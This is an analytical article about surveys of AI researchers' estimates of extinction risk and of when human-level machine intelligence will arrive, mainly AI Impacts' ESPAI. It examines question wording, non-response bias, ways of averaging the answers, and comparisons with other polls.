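The medians add up to 80%, although each respondent's answers had to total 100%. Each median is the middle answer for one category, and different people may have given the middle answers. The table therefore doesn't show a typical respondent's forecast. In 2022 the median for the worst category was again 5%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) shows what such a median leaves out by plotting every respondent's five answers side by side, ordered by the probability they gave to the worst outcome.

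"Extremely bad" is vague, since extinction is only an example of it. Later rounds added questions that ask directly for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. There are three versions, and AI Impacts assigns them at random:

- The general version asks whether future AI advances will cause such an outcome, at any time.
- The 100-year version asks the same about the next 100 years.
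- The control version asks whether humans' inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause it.

None of the three requires respondents to assume that HLMI will arrive. Anyone who finishes the survey also answers the five-outcome question, and so gives two estimates of roughly the same danger.

In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the five-outcome question, the general version and the 100-year version, and 10% for the control version. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts concludes that the median view is that extinction or something similar has at least a 5% chance, and that this result is robust across its questions. The result does seem robust to wording, but the agreement between the questions is no evidence about researchers who didn't reply.

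The 10% for the control version is odd because a consistent person can't give that version a higher probability than the general one. Extinction from failing to control an advanced AI system is also extinction caused by AI advances. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The control version probably got higher answers because it described a specific way for things to go wrong, which made the outcome easier to imagine. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned about a related bias in their 2008 survey.

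### From 5% to 10%

| Round | Venues | Respondents analysed | Median risk | Year when HLMI reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 5% (five-outcome question) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 5% (five-outcome question) | 2060 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 5% (five-outcome question and general version) | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% (general version) | 2042 |

The median answer to the general version doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. AI Impacts also combined the 2024 answers to all three direct versions, which came from 1,489 people. The combined mean was 18.2%, almost the same as the mean of 18.3% for the general version alone. Of the 1,489 people, 51% put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

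Opinion probably shifted less than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median in this range is usually 5% or 10%, and it jumps to 10% once half the respondents answer 10% or more. In 2023, just over half had already done so on one of the four questions. In 2024, 51% did so across the three direct versions combined. Even in a random sample of AI authors, chance could move that share by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction.

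Some of the change may also be because different people were publishing each year. The results are reasonable evidence that concern had grown by the end of 2024, but they don't show that the typical researcher had become twice as worried.

The median's stability at 5% from 2016 to 2023 also doesn't establish that opinion barely moved. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more could have risen steadily without changing the median, as long as they remained a minority.

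### Optimists who see a risk

The answers to the five-outcome question in 2023 don't divide respondents neatly into people who expect AI to go well and people who expect a disaster. Grace and colleagues count someone as a net optimist if they give the two good outcomes a higher combined probability than the two bad ones. For example, a person who answers 30%, 35%, 15%, 10% and 10%, from best to worst, is a net optimist, at 65% against 20%, but also sees a 10% chance of something like human extinction.

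Net optimists, who expected AI to turn out well on the whole, made up 68.3% of respondents. Of these, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. AI Impacts says there are few confident optimists or pessimists.

That claim is slightly too strong for the optimists. Of them, 48% gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. The other 52%, slightly more than a third of all respondents, gave it a lower chance, so the survey also includes a large group of researchers who expect good results and consider extinction very unlikely.

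These results are still a good reason not to infer someone's estimate of the risk from their general attitude. A researcher who says AI will probably benefit humanity could put the chance of extinction at 0.1% or at 10%. Someone who thinks the likely benefits are large enough can work on making AI more capable and also believe, without inconsistency, that it could kill everyone.

### When respondents expect HLMI

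The survey's forecasts of HLMI have changed much more than its estimates of danger. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, first reported the next result as 2059, later corrected to 2060. The corrected date was only one year earlier than the 2016 forecast, although six years had passed between the surveys.

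The date with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected the new answers in October 2023, after a year in which ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude came out. The date with a 10% chance of HLMI also moved, from 2029 to 2027. In December 2024 the 50% date moved again, to 2042, 18 years away.

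The big shift in 2023 doesn't seem to come from the question format. The fixed-periods format, which has always produced the later dates, gave a forecast of 34 years until HLMI in 2023, still sooner than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022. The questions were also nearly identical to those in earlier rounds.

Forecasts for individual tasks moved little, which is harder to explain. AI Impacts had also asked about 32 of the 39 tasks in 2022, and on average their 50% dates moved only one year earlier. Eleven of them moved later. This must be partly because respondents already expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates couldn't move much earlier. The new chatbots also seem to have changed respondents' general sense of where AI was heading more than their judgement of particular tasks.

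Respondents knew that they disagreed about when HLMI would exist. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their view of the date differed from that of a typical AI researcher, and 44% answered "not much", 46% a moderate amount, and 10% a lot.

A second question about human-level AI gets much later dates. The question is when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024, always more than half a century after the date for HLMI. This is strange, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. But the questions also differ in other ways. The one about HLMI includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the one about occupations follows questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon and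 truck driver. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap.

The gap affects how to read the estimates of danger. In 2023, "the next 100 years" meant the period up to 2123. That period includes 76 years with extremely capable machines if HLMI arrives in 2047, but only seven years of full automation if machines can't take over every occupation until 2116. A 5% risk spread over 76 years is a very different forecast from a 5% risk in the last seven, and the survey results don't show which of these respondents had in mind.

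### Safety research and the pace of development

The ESPAI also asks whether society should give more priority to AI safety research, which aims to minimise the potential risks of AI systems. In 2016, 47% of respondents said it should. This figure comes from *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), whose own survey of machine-learning researchers found that 68% wanted more priority for it. In the ESPAI of December 2024, 72% wanted more or much more.

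Most of this increase in support for safety work apparently came before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and researchers began to expect powerful AI much sooner after it. The 2021 figure comes from a different survey, though, whose wording may account for some of the increase.

Support for safety research is also a poor measure of how many people fear extinction. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* described AI safety to its respondents as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Someone who worries only about unreliable medical software would want more of that. Respondents also rate how much priority the research should get compared with the present, so their baseline changes from round to round. If the field has grown since 2016, people who choose "more" today want a larger total effort than people who chose it then.

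Respondents to these surveys come closest to a consensus in wanting more safety research, but they disagree about how fast AI should develop. AI Impacts asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. In December 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%.

A third of respondents wanted to go faster, even though half of those surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Some of that third were presumably in the half who gave a lower figure. Others may think that people AI could have saved would die during a delay, or that if careful developers slow down, reckless ones will take the lead. The published totals show that a researcher's estimate of the risk isn't enough to predict what policy they support, but not how many people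 reasoned in each of these ways.

### The age of the latest answers

AI Impacts published the results of the fourth round in 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. All participants answered before any 2025 or 2026 models were released. This gap of almost two years could be important because, although opinion changed slowly between 2016 and 2022, the expected date of HLMI moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

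More recent polls can't show whether opinion has risen, fallen or stayed the same since December 2024. The Cybernews poll of October 2026 gave a result not far from the ESPAI's 51%, but Cybernews asked far fewer people, chose them differently and used a different question.

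## How wording, sampling and averaging change the number

The 10% median from December 2024 depends on how AI Impacts worded its questions, who chose to reply, and how it summarized the replies as one figure. Critics of the ESPAI have focused on its wording and sample, and Katja Grace has answered them at length.

### Four questions about extinction

A framing effect is a change in answers that comes from the wording of a question and not from its substance. The 2023 survey is a good place to look for one, because its four questions about extinction cover much the same danger. Grace and colleagues report these results:

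| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes, assuming high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |

Some of these gaps are reasonable. Respondents should give lower estimates for a shorter period, so the difference between 41% and 47% may reflect their actual beliefs.

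The median for the control version is twice the median for the general one, but the shares behind those medians are close, at 51% and 47%. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that big between the shares about one time in ten. Chance probably isn't the whole explanation, since the same two medians came up in 2022.

The clearest framing effect is in the means. The mean was 9% for the five-outcome question, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives 16.2% for the general version. If anything, the five-outcome mean should be higher, because that question tells people to assume HLMI, and anyone who thinks the danger comes mainly from such machines should give a higher number once their arrival is certain. It was probably lower because respondents had to divide 100% among the five outcomes, and the four less terrible ones used up much of it.

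Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published in early 2024, quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He raised a common objection, that some of the questions require respondents to assume HLMI, which not every researcher expects, and that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He is right that a 5% answer to a conditional question is not a 5% forecast. But the question with that assumption got the lowest answers of the four, so the assumption can't explain the higher figures from the other three.

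Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invites speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Specifying a mechanism would probably not have lowered the numbers, because the control version, the only one that mentions a mechanism, got the highest answers. His complaint is stronger as a point about interpretation, since two people who both answer 10% may be imagining quite different events. Grace concedes a similar point in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she lists among the survey's main weaknesses that nobody knows what sort of extremely bad outcomes respondents have in mind.

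### Every task and every occupation

In December 2024, the survey's respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. The gap between these two forecasts is the survey's largest unexplained one. It was 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

Part of the difference may come from the assumption that science continues without major disruption, which only the question about tasks includes. But that assumption could explain a difference of half a century only if respondents thought it quite likely that a war or another disaster would set science back by decades.

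The questions about specific jobs, which come before the one about all occupations, seem a better explanation. The last of these job questions asks respondents to think of an occupation that will be among the last to be automated and estimate when that will happen. They then answer the question about all occupations with a very hard case in mind, and can't give an earlier date than the one they just wrote down without contradicting themselves.

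People who answer the question about tasks get no such reminder. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls "every task" a very high bar and notes that it includes physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. Some respondents may instead give a date for a very capable general system, in which case 2042 is a forecast of something less than the official definition requires.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extrapolating at the same rate gives a third estimate, a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years respondents forecast for all tasks in that round and far from the 93 years for all occupations. This is some support for the earlier date, but it comes from the same people's general sense of progress, and reaching human level in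 one area is easier than reaching it in all of them.

AI Impacts could test these explanations by removing the series of specific jobs for a random half of respondents, or by adding the assumption about science to both questions. Until someone does, a report that quotes only 2042 or only 2098 omits half of the result.

### The lightning experiment

The most extreme framing effect comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, who ran the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. They asked college graduates in different ways how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. Some first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that these answers were nearly a million times lower. A shift that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

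In her *FAQ*, Grace rejects the idea that people who answer 5% may really mean a minuscule chance. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million but feels they should enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also answer 10% or 50%, and they are unlikely to mean a tiny fraction.

These are good replies to the claim that people have tiny probabilities in mind and round them up. They are weaker against the possibility that many people have no settled probability and construct one from whatever scale they are shown. Neither format is neutral, because a percentage box suggests whole numbers from 0 to 100, while "1 in X", next to an example about lightning, suggests a large X. The experiment also changed the examples and the scale together, so the reported result doesn't show which had the larger effect.

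Grace adds that respondents who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of respondents who haven't. If 5% were a mistake, she would expect reflection to lower the numbers. But some respondents may have thought about the danger more because they already found it plausible.

She also knows of only one experiment with this result, and its participants weren't AI researchers, who are more used to working with probabilities. AI Impacts could settle much of this by giving the "1 in X" format to a random tenth of its next sample. For now, the possible effect of the answer format remains the most serious doubt about the size of the figures.

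### Researchers who don't reply

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. It could be large in the ESPAI, which had a response rate of 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024. Grace calls the 2023 rate typical or high for such a survey, citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys with over 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. Even if that is right, a survey with a normal response rate can still be badly biased.

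With a 10% response rate, the 51% of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more in December 2024 make up 5.1% of everyone invited. If *s* is the share of silent researchers who would have said the same, then

share among all invited = 0.10 × 51% + 0.90 × *s*.

| Silent researchers who see at least a 10% risk | Share among all invited |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| A quarter as many as among respondents | 17% |
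| Half as many | 28% |
| The same proportion | 51% |
| All | 95.1% |

Without assumptions about the researchers who didn't reply, the true share could be anywhere from 5.1% to 95.1%. Inviting more people, even a million, wouldn't narrow this range if the response rate were still 10%. Neither extreme is believable, but to narrow the range, AI Impacts needs evidence that researchers who don't reply resemble those who do.

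Some of its evidence concerns people who might leave once they see the topic. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". People who open the survey can look at three pages before they have to answer anything, and extinction first comes up on the third. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. Of those who answered at least one in 2023, 95% reached the end, and Grace calculates that the medians would still have been 5% even if everyone who left or skipped the question had been among the least worried. People leaving in protest therefore can't explain much of the 2023 result. This is less certain for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished.

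None of this covers people who never opened the email, for whom AI Impacts has to rely on indirect comparisons. In 2023 women were about two-thirds as likely as the average invited researcher to take part, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But only around one in ten of those invited were women, so their lower participation can't have changed the figure much. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to take part and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation lowered the figure.

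The best evidence on response bias concerns interest in the subject. Safety researchers are probably more eager than others to take part, and a few have written to AI Impacts to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% both for all respondents and for those who had given the subject little or very little thought, so the median does not depend on enthusiasts for AI safety.

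That test can't detect the opposite problem, that researchers who find the whole subject silly may decline to take part. Dietterich is one critic who did. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link for explaining why. Only 12 used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as attention moving away from present-day problems. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common such objections are.

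Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by another team, which contacted 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that the ESPAI used in 2016 and 2022. About 20% (524) replied. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 2%, compared with 5% in both of those ESPAI rounds. The difference could come from rounding, timing or small changes in the questionnaire, but it is still a reason to doubt that the typical researcher would put the chance at 5% or higher.

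### Researchers who are never invited

The calculation above covers only people who received an invitation, so it leaves out researchers at the leading AI companies who no longer publish at the six venues.

Including more researchers from leading AI companies would probably bring the forecast dates forward. Portfolio.hu notes that in another panel the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of these companies do, and their staff may lean the same way. The effect on estimates of danger is harder to guess. These researchers see the newest systems first and know more about how they fail, but people who considered the work very dangerous may have refused to join. In 2023 respondents from industry and from academia both gave medians of at least 5%, but "industry" covers far more than the leading laboratories, so the result is weak evidence of what their staff think.

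Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey also leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics. This is a fair criticism, because researchers who study the harms of AI should clearly be asked about them. Mitchell ignored her own invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her requests for more work, and she suspects that the survey therefore gets too many junior people. That may be true, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes.

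*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys like this may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Such researchers would give dates that are too early. It isn't clear which way their estimates of risk would be off, because they might expect more benefits than their colleagues but also more powerful, and therefore more dangerous, machines.

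Spending money differently could help to measure some of these errors. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the 2023 results, estimated that AI Impacts had spent $138,000 paying respondents. The commenter suggested inviting a random 4,000 people instead and offering them $100 each. This would cost no more than the original payments if up to about a third of them replied, and a third would be more than double the actual response rate. The resulting sample of about 1,300 would be large enough, since the main danger for this survey is bias rather than random error.

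Grace similarly proposes paying some people much more than the usual $50 to see what difference it makes. If the extra money brings in reluctant researchers and the answers stay the same, the majority who don't respond probably hold similar views. If the answers fall, AI Impacts would have its first direct estimate of the nonresponse bias.

### The charge of exaggeration

Scientific American ran a headline saying that the survey exaggerates the risk, and part of the article's case concerned funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both are connected to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said some people in AI are uncomfortable with that focus because they believe it diverts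 effort from other problems.

Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to respondents, whom she pays to reduce bias. In 2022 she sent invitations under several names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. She saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

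Funders can influence which questions researchers ask. An organisation that cared mostly about privacy would have produced a different questionnaire, and newspapers would have reported different percentages. It is much harder to see how funders could have influenced the answers, because AI Impacts selects people by where they published. It has also released its anonymised data and full questionnaire. Adamczewski has reanalysed the 2023 round, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the announcement of his report, points to code that anyone can use to do the same. The article's critics offer good reasons to be wary of the numbers, but no evidence that an unbiased survey would have found a lower number.

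Dietterich's broader objection is the strongest in the article. He doubts that most respondents are analyzing the risks carefully, and he would rather fund research that assesses each risk properly. Grace agrees that the figures are rough, so the two disagree mainly about whether they are worth publishing in the meantime.

### Ways of combining the answers

Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%, almost exactly the figures that the general version produced in 2023.

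The two highest answers account for nearly three-quarters of this mean. If the most worried person raises their estimate from 70% to 100%, the mean rises to 19.3% and the median doesn't change. If the two people in the middle raise theirs from 5% to 10%, the median doubles and the mean rises by only one percentage point.

Either the median or the mean alone can hide a real change. On the five-outcome question, the median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

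Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 50% has odds of 1, and a probability of 1% has odds of about 0.01. To combine *n* answers, a forecaster multiplies their odds together, takes the *n*th root and turns the result back into a probability:

O = (o<sub>1</sub> × o<sub>2</sub> × … × o<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>, and p = O / (1 + O).

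If two people answer 1% and 50%, the ordinary mean is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 9%. The advantage of the second method is that it reflects how small a low estimate is. If the first person answered one in a million instead of 1%, the ordinary mean would fall only to about 25%, even though the new answer is 10,000 times smaller.

The method fails when anyone answers 0%, because the odds are then zero and multiplying by zero gives zero. The two zeros in the example therefore make the combined answer 0%, whatever the other eight people think. An answer of 100% causes the opposite problem because its odds are infinite, and Hanania notes that answers in December 2024 reached 100%.

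An analyst can replace each zero with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on the number chosen. In the example, counting each zero as 0.1% gives a combined probability of 4.3%, while counting it as one in a million gives 1.1%. Leaving out the two people who answered zero gives 10.5%.

Nobody knows which replacement is right, because people round their answers. Grace says it wouldn't surprise her if many answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She points out that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. But it greatly changes the geometric mean of odds, which is a good reason not to use that method on these data.

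Respondents tend to choose round numbers such as 5%, 10% and 50%. An answer of 5% might stand for anything from about 3% to 7%, and some people who answer 50% may just mean that they don't know. Rounding can make the median jump, so the share of respondents above several thresholds, such as 1%, 10% and 25%, is more informative than any single average.

### Findings that survive

The most reliable result is that, in December 2024, about 760 published AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more. That count doesn't depend on how answers are averaged or on what the researchers who didn't respond think. Even if nonrespondents were only a quarter as likely as respondents to hold this view, about one in six of everyone invited would hold it. The remaining doubt is about wording, because nobody knows how many of the 760 would have given a far smaller number in the "1 in X" format.

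The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk is much more fragile, because it fails if the researchers who didn't respond are even slightly less worried than those who did. The 5% median from 2023 is only a little less fragile. In that survey, the response rate was 15%, and 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The median for everyone invited would drop below 5% if fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would have done the same.

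The forecast dates are unreliable, but there is good evidence that they have moved earlier since 2022. The move appears both in the forecast for all tasks and in the one for all occupations. Non-response bias would have to have changed a lot between rounds to produce it, and the response rate had fallen by only two points when the biggest shift came in 2023.

Disagreement among researchers is also hard to attribute to rounding or to who responded. In December 2024, the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%, far too wide a spread for rounding to have caused. Researchers as a whole could agree much more than this only if nearly all of those who didn't answer agreed with one another, and nothing in AI Impacts' tests suggests that they do.

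## How answers differ between groups of experts

Few of the published AI researchers who answer the ESPAI are particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. People who work on AI safety tend to give higher probabilities in surveys run by other organisers. In most surveys of researchers at large, respondents have worried about other things, but they were rarely asked for a probability.

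### Safety specialists

In 2021 an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed people who studied the long-term effects of AI at six organisations, including OpenAI and Google's DeepMind. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. This outcome includes more than extinction, since humanity could survive and still lose most of what it might have achieved. The median of the 44 answers was 30%, and the mean was 40%.

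The answers varied greatly by employer. The median answer was 70% among MIRI's staff and 26% among OpenAI's, although both groups were very small. Only 27 respondents named an employer, and five of them worked at MIRI.

Another survey from about the same time got a much lower figure from a similar community. Its 75 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though the question also covered people deliberately misusing AI, which should have pushed the answers up. However, the organisers had approached more organisations, and only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. The answer format may also have had an effect, since respondents picked from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make a low answer seem normal. In the MIRI employee's survey, by contrast, some respondents knew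 the organiser's views and may have leaned towards them.

Responses from MIRI's staff don't explain most of the gap. Without them and the respondents who named no employer, the median in the MIRI employee's survey is still 26%. The typical AI safety researcher's estimate at that time could be reported as 10% or 30%, depending on the survey.

The February 2026 survey reached a more senior group, the attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

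Nobody who responded to the summit's survey answered below 5%, while a quarter of the AI authors surveyed in December 2024 answered 1% or less. People with that view either don't attend the summit or don't answer its survey.

Respondents also interpreted the question in different ways. One was thinking mostly of the indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

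When the results came out, one critic described an "echo chamber" effect, in which the organisers invite people partly because they share certain ideas, have them read memos by prominent members of the community, and then report that leaders in the field agree. The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk attracts people who worry about it, but they thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos. The guest list could also skew the estimate in either direction. Commenters named several groups that the summit may under-represent. Some, such as MIRI and campaigners for a pause in AI development, would probably have given higher numbers, and academic machine-learning researchers lower ones.

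### Researchers at large

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024 and chose not to ask for probabilities (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020, and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed are 4.3% of the invitations.

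Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk.

Karanam, who did most of the sorting, took this to mean that the profession isn't worried about extinction. She answers the title question of her paper, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with "Our survey suggests not". But respondents had to name their single biggest worry, so someone who gives extinction a 10% chance and is sure that fake videos will disrupt the next election could sincerely write "misinformation". Oren Etzioni made a similar mistake in 2016 when he treated answers about the date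 of superintelligence as answers about its danger.

The 3.4% is also a narrow count, because it omits two categories close to what the ESPAI asks about. Of all answers, 4.0% were about keeping AI under control or in line with human values, and 1.0% were about humans losing their agency. The three categories together cover at most 8.4% of answers, since one answer can fall into several.

If half of all AI researchers really believed there was at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, as the ESPAI's percentages suggest, more than 8.4% of UCL's respondents would presumably have mentioned it first. The surveys sampled different people, which may explain part of the difference, as UCL's included social scientists and researchers who apply AI in other fields. ESPAI respondents may also be thinking of a danger a century away, because the general version of the question has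 no time limit. Or many people may give a number when a survey asks for one and otherwise rarely think about the risk. This fits the ESPAI's finding that respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same median as everyone else.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and for asking for probabilities in a way that hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. The first criticism is reasonable, because knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone good at predicting the next century. The second is much weaker, since the ESPAI's answers range from 0% to 100% and AI Impacts publishes the full distribution. Each team's choice of question also suited its outlook. AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, while the UCL team considers such risks speculative and wants more attention for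 present-day harms.

Among the UCL respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. Those in the larger group may still have considered the risks large. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits and only 21% were simply positive.

In the same year, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center surveyed a different mix of people. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) listed authors and speakers from 21 conferences and emailed 7,933 of those who lived in the United States. The conferences included business events and two on AI ethics, so the survey partly met Margaret Mitchell's complaint that the ESPAI leaves out people who study the harms of AI. Pew offered $25 for completing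 the survey after the first few hundred invitations drew very few replies. In total, 1,013 experts responded, and Pew warns that the results represent only the people who answered.

Pew's key findings cover jobs, misinformation, bias and regulation, but don't include an estimate of extinction risk. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Among the experts, 63% of men expected a positive effect, compared with 36% of women, so the mix of men and women in a sample can noticeably affect its results.

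These figures don't conflict with the ESPAI's, since many of its net optimists also saw a serious risk of extinction.

### The Cybernews poll

Cybernews polled 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of those polled found it very plausible that an AI system capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not plausible at all.

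"Major risk" is a much weaker phrase than "extinction". It is also unclear how someone who expects no such system within five years should answer the question. That group could be large, since 35% thought AI would take between three and 25 years to reach that point.

The sample is the poll's biggest weakness. Anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning could qualify, even if the paper was not peer-reviewed. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy reports how Cybernews found its respondents or how many people declined. Even with a random sample, the true figure behind the 30.4% could easily be anywhere between about 20% and 40%. The poll also took place about three weeks after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a widely reported warning about extinction. The publicity may have led some respondents to take part or to answer differently.

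The answer format also matters. When Cybernews asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend. In the UCL survey, existential risk and control together came to at most 7.4%. Cybernews seems to have offered a short list of options, and people are more likely to pick a worry from a list than to think of it themselves. Opinion may well also have shifted in the two years between the surveys. Misuse by humans came first in both.

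| Survey | Fieldwork | Who took part | Answers analysed | Result closest to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey by MIRI employee | 2021 | Researchers at six organisations | 44 | Median 30% for a drastically worse future |
| UCL | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 | 3% of answers name existential risk as the main worry |
| Pew | August–October 2024 | US authors and speakers from 21 conferences | 1,013 | No estimate among the key findings |
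| ESPAI | December 2024 | Authors at six leading venues | 1,580 | Median 10%, no time limit |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | Leaders in existential risk and AI safety | 59 | Median 25% before 2100, from any cause |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | Authors of AI papers | 103 | Over 40% give at least 10% to an AI catastrophe this century |

### Well-known individuals

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 also led newspapers to collect estimates from prominent people, including his colleague Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high.

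Others gave warnings without a number. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). He had just joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, according to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026).

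Several well-known sceptics also declined to give a percentage. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers any figure a wild guess, but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In a Scripps News report, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody can prove or disprove the predictions. In the same report, Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and has a doctorate in microbiology, wants a chain of physical evidence before governments act on them.

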